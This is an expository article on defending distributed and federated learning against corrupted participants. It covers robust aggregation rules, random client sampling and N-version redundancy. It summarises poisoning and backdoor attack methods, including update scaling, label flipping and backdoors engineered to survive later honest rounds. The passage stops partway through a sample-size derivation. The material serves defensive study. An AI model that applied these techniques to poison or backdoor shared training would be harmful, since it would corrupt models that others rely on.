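# Random sampling and N-version redundancy as defences against corrupted participants in distributed learning

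## How corrupted participants damage shared training, and the standard defence

In distributed learning, many computers train one machine-learning model at the same time. The participants may be phones, hospitals that cannot pool their records, or racks of processors in a single building. A central server keeps the model and runs the training in rounds. In each round, every participant computes a proposed change, or *update*, to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and sends it to the server. The server then merges the updates into one.

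The server acts on whatever updates it receives, so a participant with a faulty chip or a hostile owner can send one that makes the model worse. Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and others about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. "Corrupted" is a plainer word that covers both accident and malice.

The standard defence is *robust aggregation*, in which the server merges updates using a rule that limits the effect of outliers. A second family of defences selects participants at random, so that an attacker cannot count on taking part. A third, N-version redundancy, comes from software engineering. It produces several versions of a model or computation and takes a vote on their outputs. All three modify the ordinary training loop.

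### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, the participants are called *clients*, and each client's data stay with that client. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the term "federated learning" and federated averaging, the algorithm on which most later work builds.

A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains the model for a few passes over its own examples, which it does not share, and sends back either the new parameters or their difference from the old ones. The server uses a weighted average of these updates to produce the next round's model, weighting each client by its number of examples. McMahan and colleagues sampled a fraction of the clients purely for efficiency, because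 adding more brought diminishing returns in their experiments. They expressly left clients that send corrupted updates out of scope.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives rough sizes for training on phones: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A phone typically joins only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and 5% or more of the phones the server picks are expected to drop out. Most phones take part at most once in a training run. When hospitals or banks train together, there are only two to a hundred or so of them, and the same ones take part round after round, so a corrupted member can attack every time.

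Training inside a datacentre follows the same loop but gives the server far more control. The operator owns the whole dataset, can shuffle it, and decides which machine, or *worker*, computes on which part. It can give the same part to three workers and compare their answers, or recompute a suspicious answer itself. A server that coordinates phones can do neither, because it has no access to the data behind an update and so cannot work out what the update should have been. Avent and colleagues note that defences based on repeated work and shuffled data often come with rigorous guarantees, but generally assume the server has access to the data, so they do not carry over directly to federated learning.

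### One bad update is enough

Suppose five clients of equal weight train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the updates A = (1, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (2, 1) and D = (4, 4), whose average is (2, 2). The fifth client, E, is corrupted, and its owner wants the server to apply (10, −10). For the five updates to have that average, they must add up to (50, −50). The honest four add up to (8, 8), so E sends (42, −58), and the server applies (10, −10).

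*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single corrupted worker can make a weighted sum of updates equal any vector, whatever non-zero weights the server assigns. Weighting workers by how much data they hold is therefore no protection, because a worker with a small weight can send a larger vector. To produce an exact result, the attacker must know every other worker's update. The proof assumes this knowledge, which the owner of one phone would lack. An attacker without it has less precise control but can still ruin the model. If E sends (5000, −5000) without knowing the other updates, the average lands near (1000, −1000).

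Corrupted updates can do damage without being that conspicuous. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at random among 40 machines. On two of the machines (5%), they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9. Those two machines then followed the protocol exactly and sent updates of moderate size. Under plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. With a convolutional neural network and ten machines, one of them corrupted, it fell from 94.3% to 77.3%.

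### Means and ends of an attack

Yin and colleagues subjected those machines to *data poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data but the client's software runs as it should. Client E's owner went further and falsified the update. Since every poisoned dataset produces some update, an attacker who can falsify updates can do anything that a poisoner can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that falsification is provably stronger, but they knew of no formal statement of this. However, they also noted that far more clients may be able to poison data than to falsify updates.

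Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that falsified updates can make training less stable than data poisoning does. They measured instability as the most that replacing a single training example held by an honest worker can change the trained model's error on any one example. The less stable the procedure, the weaker the guarantee that good performance in training carries over to unseen data. The result assumes that b of n workers are corrupted, that the server uses a robust rule known to be optimal for training error, and that the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Data poisoning then adds instability of order b/(n − b), while falsified updates add at least the order of √(b/(n − 2b)) once b reaches a third of n. With 45 corrupted workers out of 100, the expressions equal 0.82 and 2.12, constant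 factors aside. As b approaches half of n, the first approaches 1 and the second grows without limit.

Intuitively, the gap exists because an attacker who falsifies updates can watch the traffic and change tactics during training, while a poisoner must commit to a dataset beforehand, and the resulting updates stay within the limits of the loss function. Boudou and colleagues had no strong lower bound for corrupted minorities below a third, so the size of the gap there remains unsettled. Unfortunately, small minorities are the more likely case in practice.

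Attackers may also have different goals. An *untargeted attack* lowers accuracy in general, while a *backdoor* causes errors only on inputs that carry a trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then misclassifies any photograph of a green car that carries the mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the car's green colour, in which case no mark is needed. Backdoors may need fewer corrupted clients than untargeted attacks, and they are hard for the server to notice. The same survey reports an experiment by Bhagoji and others in which corrupting 10% of the devices was enough to plant a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server. It also warns that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors. Robust aggregation therefore offers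 limited protection, because a model can still fail on a handful of special inputs when the merged update stays near the honest average.

### Three robust rules

Yin and colleagues analyse two rules that treat each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle of the values that clients propose for a parameter. For the first parameter, the five clients above propose 1, 1, 2, 4 and 42, so the median is 2. For the second, they propose −58, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the median is 1. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share β of the values from each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, it drops one value from each end, leaving 1, 2 and 4 for the first parameter (mean 2.33) and 1, 1 and 2 for the second (mean 1.33).

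*Krum*, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. To withstand b corrupted clients out of n, the server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours. It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With five clients and b = 1, two neighbours count. Update A lies at squared distance 1 from B and 1 from C, so it scores 2. B and C score 3 each, D scores 26, and E scores more than 10,000, so the server applies A.

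The score must count only near neighbours. If it included all the updates, two corrupted clients could cooperate. One would send a very distant vector to pull the centre away from the honest updates, and the other would send the vector at that displaced centre, which would be selected.

| Rule | Merged update | Squared distance from the honest average (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (10, −10) | 208 |
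| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | (2.33, 1.33) | 0.56 |
| Krum, b = 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |

All three rules exclude E, but none recovers (2, 2) exactly. The digit experiments gave similar results. With the two machines using flipped labels, the median restored accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%, close to the original 88.0%. For the neural network, the figures were 87.4% and 90.7%, compared with 94.3% without corruption, so the protection was only partial. Both tests split the data at random, which is the easiest setting for such rules.

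Every rule has a *tolerance threshold*, a share of corrupted updates beyond which its guarantee no longer holds. The median of five values can tolerate two corrupted ones, but an attacker who controls three can set the result. The trimmed mean works as long as β is at least the corrupted share, so the server has to set an upper bound on that share in advance, which the median does not require. The proof for Krum requires 2b + 2 < n, so five clients allow for only one corrupted client. No rule's threshold can exceed one half in general, because if half of the clients send one thing and half another, the server cannot tell from the updates which half is honest. The threshold applies to the updates of a single round, where an unlucky draw can make the corrupted share much higher than it is in the whole population.

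### A formal criterion

To compare rules on one scale, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a robustness criterion, and Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, applied it to federated averaging. Let b be less than n/2. A rule F is *(n, b, κ)-robust* if, for all possible updates w₁, …, wₙ and for every subset S that contains n − b of them,

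‖F(w₁, …, wₙ) − m_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖wᵢ − m_S‖²,

where m_S is the average of the updates in S, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over the updates in S. In words: the squared error of the merged update, as an estimate of the honest average, is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition covers every subset of the right size because the server does not know which one is the honest one. A small κ means a good rule. If the honest updates all agree, their variance is zero and any rule that meets the criterion returns their common value exactly.

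In the toy example the honest updates lie at squared distances 2, 1, 1 and 8 from their average, so their variance is 3. Krum's squared error was 2, so its κ must be at least 2/3, and other cases push it higher. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, shows that no rule can have a κ below q = b/(n − 2b). Leaving out constant factors, its bounds on κ are q(1 + q) for the trimmed mean, 1 + q for Krum and (1 + q)² for the median. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, q is 0.125 and the three bounds are about 0.14, 1.13 and 1.27. With 40 out of 100, q is 2 and they are 6, 3 and 9. When few clients are corrupted, the trimmed mean is close to the best possible, whereas the bounds for Krum and the median never drop below 1.

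A stricter requirement is that the merged update lie inside the region that the honest updates span. In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) explain why practical rules don't guarantee this. For a model with d parameters, the guarantee is possible only if fewer than n/(d + 1) of the n clients are corrupted, so a model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate one corrupted client. They propose a looser condition, that the merged update's distance from the centre of the smallest ball enclosing the honest updates be at most a constant multiple of the ball's radius. Their rule achieves a multiple below √2 whenever a majority of clients is honest.

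### When honest clients differ

Client D in the toy example is honest, but its update, (4, 4), stands apart because its data are unusual, and Krum scored it far worse than the other three. This is normal on real phones, since each device's data reflect its owner's habits. Researchers call such data non-identical (or "non-iid", or heterogeneous).

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that robust aggregation rules can fail even when no worker is corrupted. If an odd number of workers hold the values +1 and −1 alternately, the true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. They then trained a digit classifier with 20 workers, none of them corrupted, on unbalanced data that differed from worker to worker. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. In effect, the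 robust rules had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the others. On identically distributed data, all three had scored between 97.7% and 98.8%. Larger batches do not help, because they make each worker's update more precise without making it more similar to the other workers' updates.

The failure comes from trying to select a typical client when none exists, so it does not extend to every robust rule. In the same test, *centred clipping*, which shortens updates that are too far from a reference point and then averages all of them, scored 98.78%.

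Some of the damage is unavoidable, though, because a corrupted client can pass for an unusual honest one, and this gets easier the more honest clients differ. G² denotes a bound on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients (their directions of steepest change in error) and the mean of those gradients. For gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that after T rounds the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero at a solution, is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Longer training reduces only the second term. They also cite a lower bound from Karimireddy and colleagues, which shows that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (b/n)·G².

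The usual remedy is to blend the updates before filtering them. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing*, which sorts the updates at random into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the averages. This cuts the variance among honest inputs by a factor of s. But one corrupted update spoils its whole bucket, so the corrupted share can also rise by a factor of s. *Nearest neighbour mixing*, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its n − b nearest updates, itself included. In the toy example, all four honest updates become (2, 2), E becomes (11.5, −13.5), and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return (2, 2). This was easy because E is so far from the honest updates. A corrupted update closer to them would enter their averages, which is why the attacks that evade robust rules use updates close to the honest ones. *ByzFL* (González,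 Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing these defences, includes both methods because robust rules on their own can wrongly treat honest clients as outliers.

### N-version programming

Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in 1977 to address a related problem, software faults that testing has missed. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, the versions run on the same input, and a voter passes on the most common answer. Three versions can mask the failure of any one. Identical copies would protect only against machine failures, because they would all contain the same bugs. The scheme depends on the versions failing on different inputs, which has to be checked empirically. In distributed learning, a version can be a whole model trained by one group of clients, or one worker's result for a computation that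 other workers also carry out.

The second kind can require a lot of computation. Blanchard and colleagues considered state machine replication, the classical method in distributed systems, in which every machine carries out every step. They rejected it for training, arguing that distributing the work is pointless if every worker must process the same data.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act at four points in the training loop. The first is the selection of participants. Federated averaging already draws clients at random, so a defence here adds little overhead, but it works only if attackers cannot rig the draw. The second is aggregation, when the server combines the updates. Most robust aggregation rules must be given an estimate of b. The third is prediction. A server can train several models on separate groups of clients and have them vote on each prediction, though each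 model then learns from less data. The fourth is the computation itself, which the server can have several workers repeat so that it can compare their results. This requires the server to be able to hand out the data, so it is mainly an option in datacentres. Designers can combine these measures, as bucketing does by adding a random draw to the aggregation step.

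## What random selection of clients does to an attacker's influence

Federated averaging already selects clients at random each round, a step McMahan and colleagues introduced to save communication. Whether this also protects the model depends on the attack. Some attacks need a large share of the clients in one round, some need corrupted clients to be selected often, and some need a corrupted client to be selected only once.

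### Three effects of a uniform draw

A fraction q of a population of N clients is corrupted. In each round the server draws k clients at random, with every set of k equally likely. The draw affects three quantities differently.

The expected share of corrupted clients in a round stays at q for any sample size k. Each selected client is corrupted with probability q, so a round contains kq corrupted clients on average.

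Randomly selecting k of N clients each round lowers each client's participation rate from 1 to k/N, so a client joins about Tk/N of T rounds.

Random selection makes the corrupted share vary more from round to round. If all N clients took part, the share would be exactly q every time. In a random sample of k clients, the number of corrupted clients follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. One draw has variance q(1−q), and averaging k nearly independent draws divides this by k. The variance of the share is therefore about q(1−q)/k when the sample is a small part of the population, as Maric and Abbas (2026) point out in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. Making the sample 100 times smaller makes the standard deviation of the share ten times larger, and in small samples an unlucky draw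 can produce a corrupted majority.

Random selection by itself does little to limit a corrupted client's total influence. Suppose the server samples k of N clients each round and uses *norm-bounding*, shrinking any update longer than a fixed length τ to that length before taking the plain average. One appearance can then move the model by at most τ/k. Over T rounds a client appears about Tk/N times, so its total push is at most about Tτ/N, which does not depend on k. If every client took part in every round, this limit would be the same, but the push would be spread over more, smaller updates. So once the server limits the size of updates, sampling helps only if the model recovers between pushes or the attack needs several rounds in a row.

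### One corrupted client in a million, then ten thousand

Suppose the server draws 1,000 clients per round from a population of a million, and one client is corrupted. That client has a 0.1% chance of joining any given round, so it appears once every 1,000 rounds on average. Over 1,000 rounds, it has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never appearing. Over 10,000 rounds, the upper end of the range that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives for training on phones, it appears ten times on average.

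When a corrupted client is rarely selected, random sampling protects well against any attack that the client would have to sustain over many rounds. It does not protect against an attack that needs only one round, because a single large enough update ruins a plain average. The server therefore also has to limit the size of updates, so that the client supplies only one thousandth of the average in the rare rounds it joins.

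Suppose 1% of the population, or 10,000 clients, is corrupted. A round contains ten of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the corrupted share of a round usually lies between 0.4% and 1.6%. Each corrupted client still appears in only one round in 1,000 on average. But if one attacker controls them all, that attacker has at least one client in all but about four of every 100,000 rounds.

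With a sample of 1,000 clients, the corrupted share stays close to 1% in every round, far below the tolerance threshold of any standard robust rule, but there are no longer rounds without corrupted clients in which the model might recover. With a sample of 50, about 61% of rounds would have no corrupted clients, but the standard deviation of the corrupted share would rise from 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

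### The argument from rarity

Some researchers hold that selection from a very large population is itself a defence. The case appears in Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, and Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, restate much of it before attacking it. It has three premises:

1. Corrupting clients is expensive, so an attacker controls only a tiny share of a large population.
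2. The server rarely draws any particular corrupted client.
3. Between appearances, honest updates wash out the damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who buys phones pays about $25 for each and then has to break into its operating system. The attacker could instead rent a large botnet or compromise a popular app. The attacker must also evade anti-malware services and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app's training code changes. A team able to do this could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. The researchers conclude that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to about 0.1% of clients, or falsify the updates of up to about 0.01%.

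Even those tiny shares can amount to many devices. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Leading attack papers had assumed a share of 25%, which would be 250 million phones.

*XFED* (2026) disputes the premise, arguing that one campaign could capture a significant number of clients through malware, a flaw in a widely used application or a compromised software update. If so, cost would not grow in step with the number of devices. *BadSampler* (2024) treats a corrupted share of up to 10% as practical for data poisoning, a hundred times the ceiling in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Shejwalkar and colleagues had partly answered this objection by arguing that someone able to corrupt a double-digit percentage of clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well, and then no defence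 run by the server would help. That argument applies better to a hijacked update than to ordinary malware. Both sides rely more on judgements of plausibility than on counts of captured clients.

Random selection makes it rare for any one client to take part in a round, but an attacker who controls several clients may take part often. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider a server that draws ten of 100 clients per round. They put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and call it almost impossible. That figure is correct for one client. An attacker who controls ten of the 100, the top of the range they consider practical, has at least one client selected in 67% of rounds, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

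In the paper's other example, the attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having four or more in a round. Sampling hinders attacks that need several corrupted clients at once much more than it hinders attacks that need one.

Random participation weakens attacks in experiments. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), which tests a way of hiding malicious changes from detectors, found that attacks increased error less when the server sampled clients than when every client took part. It attributed the difference to corrupted clients missing some rounds. Even so, with 10% of clients corrupted, the hiding method improved existing attacks in 23 of 24 cases.

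### Whether honest rounds undo an attack

Honest clients' updates correct an attack's damage only if the damage causes errors on those clients' data. An untargeted attack raises the error on ordinary inputs, and the next honest updates reduce it. If no honest client holds inputs with a backdoor's trigger, no honest update corrects the backdoor directly, and it fades only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters.

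Even for untargeted attacks, some of the apparent recovery occurs because the attacks' own effects partly cancel out across rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) found this in earlier attack methods, in which corrupted clients sent similar updates within a round but did not keep to a consistent direction from one round to the next. The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps a consistent direction and adjusts its strength as it goes. An attacker who plans across rounds therefore loses less influence between the rounds in which its clients are selected than the older experiments suggested.

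Wen and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be built to survive the honest updates that follow it. An ordinary backdoor attack picks the update that works best in the current round. Their attacker instead simulates the next several rounds:

1. It draws small batches from its own data to stand in for the other clients.
2. It computes the updates that those clients would send, and averages them with its own in the first simulated round.
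3. It simulates several more rounds without taking part again (eight in the main image test, which makes nine simulated rounds in all).
4. It adds up the backdoor error and the ordinary error of the simulated models, and adjusts its original update to reduce the total.

The resulting update avoids changes that other clients would soon overwrite. In the main tests, the server applied norm-bounding, and one corrupted client took part in 50 or 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500. Training then continued without that client until round 2,000. In the run that the paper plots for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with non-identical data, backdoor accuracy stayed at around 65% after the attack window, against 25% for the older attack. The gap was smaller in the average over five runs, measured after the last attack, at 73.8% against 47.6%. The average was 31.3% against 11.0%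 in a next-word task built from Reddit posts, and only 29.9% against 26.9% in a sentiment task.

Even in a large population, an attacker needs few clients to take part in 100 rounds out of 500. If each round draws 1,000 clients from a million, an attacker who controls about 220 of the million (0.02%) has at least one client in a fifth of all rounds. Dilution matters more than frequency, because the experiment averaged only ten updates per round, which gave the corrupted one a weight of a tenth. In a round of 1,000 its weight would be a thousandth, and the tests do not show that the backdoor would work at that weight. Wen and colleagues also designed the attack specifically against norm-bounding, and report that Krum, a variant of Krum and the median all mitigate it.

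Backdoors from later attacks have lasted longer. In *SPA* (2025), three corrupted clients, still subject to random selection, attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. With no defence in place, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds afterwards. SPA ties the trigger to features that the model already uses for the target class, so honest training is less likely to remove the backdoor.

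*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) ran a similar test against FLAME, a defence that clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. The experimenters removed all corrupted clients after 400 rounds. Two older backdoors gradually became less accurate, but the paper's new one remained highly accurate.

Infrequent participation weakens a backdoor. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous and sparse attacks and found that average peak backdoor accuracy was lower under sparse attacks, at 56.7% rather than 77.1% with federated averaging and 54.2% rather than 72.6% with a variant called FedProx. But rounds without an attacker did not remove the backdoor on their own, and it could stay active at a lower level.

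The assumption that an attack's effects wash out is therefore reasonable for untargeted attacks but unreliable for backdoors, where it holds only if the attacker uses an older method. It is unclear whether an attacker could establish a durable backdoor at all if each corrupted update were one among a thousand.

### A test at production scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with the small shares of corrupted clients that they considered realistic. Earlier work had typically used 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20% to 50% of them corrupted. The new experiments used between 1,000 and 34,000 clients and sampled 25 or 50 of them per round. The data, which differed between clients, came from FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10, and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes).

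The data-poisoning attacks flipped labels, either by a fixed rule or to the label that a stand-in model assigned the lowest probability. Corrupted clients could also fabricate up to 50,000 extra examples by adding noise, while an honest client had only about 20 to 50 examples. The attacks that falsified updates included three from earlier papers and a new one called projected gradient ascent. It trains the model to do worse on honest data, then scales the resulting update to the size that shifts the server's merged update furthest. The attacker knew which aggregation rule the server used.

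Against plain averaging there is no need for such care, so the attacker simply multiplied a harmful update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰. The paper's introduction gives these results for plain averaging:

| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | Rounds | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Falsified updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
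| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The authors conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They attribute this to client sampling, which leaves many rounds with no corrupted clients.

The paper's loss figures for FEMNIST are inconsistent. Its introduction implies losses of 2 points for poisoned data and 10 for falsified updates, but a later section gives about 5 and 2. At the stated population sizes, 0.01% of clients is three clients for FEMNIST but less than one for each of the other two datasets, so the results for those two are hard to interpret as counts of clients.

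A bigger problem is that Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by comparing the *best* accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. With three corrupted clients among 34,000, a run of 500 rounds has about an 89% chance of selecting at least one of them. They also say that one such client, once selected, prevents any further learning under plain averaging. A model could reach 73% in round 200, collapse in round 201 and still score 73%. The measure suits an operator who tests every version and keeps the best, but it makes plain averaging look much safer than it is for anyone who deploys the final version.

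Attacks had less effect on defended servers. The study tested norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which applies Krum repeatedly to select several updates and then averages them. At the corrupted shares considered realistic, every attack reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three datasets. At a share of 1%, which is ten to a hundred times higher, the loss was below one point in most settings.

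In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients corrupted and sending the strongest falsified updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. Norm-bounding, the simplest defence, lost less than 5%, so slow poisoning had some effect on it.

Norm-bounding otherwise did about as well as the more elaborate rules, and with 10% of the FEMNIST clients corrupted it lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean. It also needs little computation, which grows in proportion to the number of updates, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 clients. The paper therefore questions whether production systems need sophisticated robust aggregation against untargeted attacks. It also describes limiting how many examples each client may contribute as an effective defence against data poisoning.

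It is less clear that sampling explains the robustness when the server has a defence. Changing the number of clients drawn per round made no noticeable difference, except for falsified updates under plain averaging, where a larger sample made the attack more damaging because it included corrupted clients more often. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the sample size cancels out once updates have bounded length. The study also simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round, so there was no sampling. Data poisoning had a negligible effect there too, even under plain averaging. The authors did not test falsified updates in this setting because they thought an attacker was unlikely to break into a bank or hospital and stay there. The small share of corrupted clients seems to explain most of the robustness, and a random draw leaves that share unchanged.

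### What later work confirms and disputes

Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that idealised experiments overstate the risk of backdoors. They tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, using plain averaging and 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were corrupted and ten were drawn each round. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training, rather than using the final score, and measured how much it fluctuated.

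Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but results under practical conditions depended heavily on the dataset. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained consistently effective while three others were much weaker. One attack briefly did well on Purchase100, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still achieved high success on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Adding corrupted clients did not reliably make an attack stronger.

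The practical conditions also included uneven data, slower devices and failed uploads, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of random selection. It also does not report results for untargeted attacks, and its population is far smaller than those Shejwalkar and colleagues used.

The clearest challenge to simple defences is *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that robust aggregation and norm-bounding stop updates that deviate a lot from the honest ones but necessarily let small deviations through, and that an attacker can learn to keep its deviations small enough to pass. Its attacks broke 13 existing defences with at most four corrupted clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. It proposes combining such a defence with a second step that fine-tunes the merged model on a small set of clean data. *DOPA* (2025) also describes a backdoor from a single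 client, with success close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds under two defences and for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* sees every honest update before sending its own, which the owner of a few phones could not do. It also controls one client in 20, or 5% of the population, which is 50 to 500 times the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The two studies are compatible, since Shejwalkar and colleagues examine untargeted attacks by a tiny minority, while *Hammer and Anvil* covers backdoors under worst-case assumptions. But the earlier finding that norm-bounding is enough does not extend to backdoors.

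Researchers also disagree about how many systems have even that much protection. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators, and for 11 of them they list no defence against poisoning. Wen and colleagues describe norm-bounding as widely adopted in industrial systems.

### Random selection and the reconstruction of private data

Some papers propose random selection against a different threat, which is that clients' updates can reveal their private data. An attacker who sees a client's gradients may be able to reconstruct its training examples. A client that sits out a round exposes nothing in that round. Success against reconstruction would not show that a model resists poisoning, because reconstruction depends on what honest clients disclose, while poisoning depends on what corrupted clients send.

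*Random Client Selection on Contrastive Federated Learning for Tabular Data* (Ginanjar, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions both reconstruction and poisoning, but its experiments cover only poisoning. Organisations hold different features of the same records, and corrupted clients multiply their model parameters by a constant, such as 0.1 or 2. The paper concludes that random selection is an effective defence, but its results suggest the opposite. On nine of the ten datasets, the reported failure rate was 31.58% when the server used only 20% of the clients, and zero when it used all of them.

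## Rounds in which corrupted clients outnumber honest ones

If every client takes part in every round, an honest majority in the population is also an honest majority in each round. A random sample of clients can contain more corrupted clients than honest ones, so robust aggregation can fail even when the corrupted share of the population is well below the aggregation rule's tolerance threshold.

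### The odds of a corrupted majority

Suppose B of N clients are corrupted and the server draws k of them at random. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of a corrupted majority as the fraction of possible samples that contain more than k/2 corrupted clients:

P = Σ C(B, i) · C(N − B, k − i) / C(N, k), summed over every i greater than k/2,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the population is much larger than the sample, taking out one client barely changes the mix that remains, and a simpler binomial formula gives nearly the same answer:

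P ≈ Σ C(k, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, over the same values of i, with q = B/N.

If 20% of clients are corrupted and ten are drawn per round, the binomial formula gives a 0.64% chance that corrupted clients outnumber honest ones, or about one round in 157. The exact probability is 0.61% for a population of 1,000 and 0.39% for a population of 100. Allouah and colleagues cite a bound of (k − 1)/(N − 1) on the difference between the binomial and exact probabilities, where k is the number of clients drawn and N is the population. For ten clients drawn from a million, the bound is less than 0.001 percentage points.

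The server draws a new sample of clients each round, so the chance of at least one corrupted majority in T rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵀ, where P is the chance in a single round. When P is 0.64%, the chance over 500 rounds is 96%. For the population of 100, it is 86% over the same number of rounds.

Drawing 50 clients instead of ten makes a corrupted majority roughly 13,000 times rarer. A majority then requires at least 26 corrupted clients when the expected number is ten, which happens about once in two million rounds. The chance of seeing one in 500 rounds is about one in 4,000.

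| Corrupted share | Clients drawn | Corrupted majority in a given round | Corrupted majority at least once in 500 rounds | Half or more corrupted at least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.015% | 7% | 56% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.64% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 50 | 0.00005% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 50 | 0.09% | 37% | 69% |

The last column matters because no rule can withstand equal numbers of corrupted and honest clients, and some rules fail with fewer corrupted clients. Krum can withstand at most three corrupted updates out of ten, but when 20% of all clients are corrupted, a random sample of ten includes four or more of them in 12% of rounds. A trimmed mean with β = 0.2, set to match the overall share, drops two values from each end, but the sample includes three or more corrupted clients in 32% of rounds. The operator therefore has to configure the rule for the worst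 sample they expect the server to draw, rather than for the population average.

### How large a sample is large enough

Allouah and colleagues turned this into a condition on two numbers the server controls: the sample size k, and the number c of corrupted clients per sample that its rule is set to withstand. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi assumed that corrupted clients always made up less than a third of the sample, which random sampling does not ensure.

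In the extreme case where the server draws one client per round, drawing a corrupted client even once gives that client control of the model. Training is therefore safe only if the server draws an honest client in all T rounds, which has probability (1 − q)ᵀ when a fraction q of clients is corrupted. With 20% corrupted, this probability falls to about 1% after 20 rounds.

For larger samples, let ε be the risk that the operator will accept over the whole run. The condition is

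k · D(c/k, q) ≥ ln(T/ε), where D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

and c/k must lie between q and one half. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how surprising a corrupted share of x would be in a sample from a population whose true share is y. It is zero when x equals y and grows as they move apart.

The proof has two steps. A Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for unlikely samples, shows that a round contains c or more corrupted clients with probability at most e^(−k·D). Adding this up over T rounds gives a total risk of at most T · e^(−k·D), and the condition keeps that below ε. (If the server draws everybody, chance plays no part and the condition is unnecessary.)

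The most generous setting for c is just under half the sample. Putting that into the condition gives a minimum sample size:

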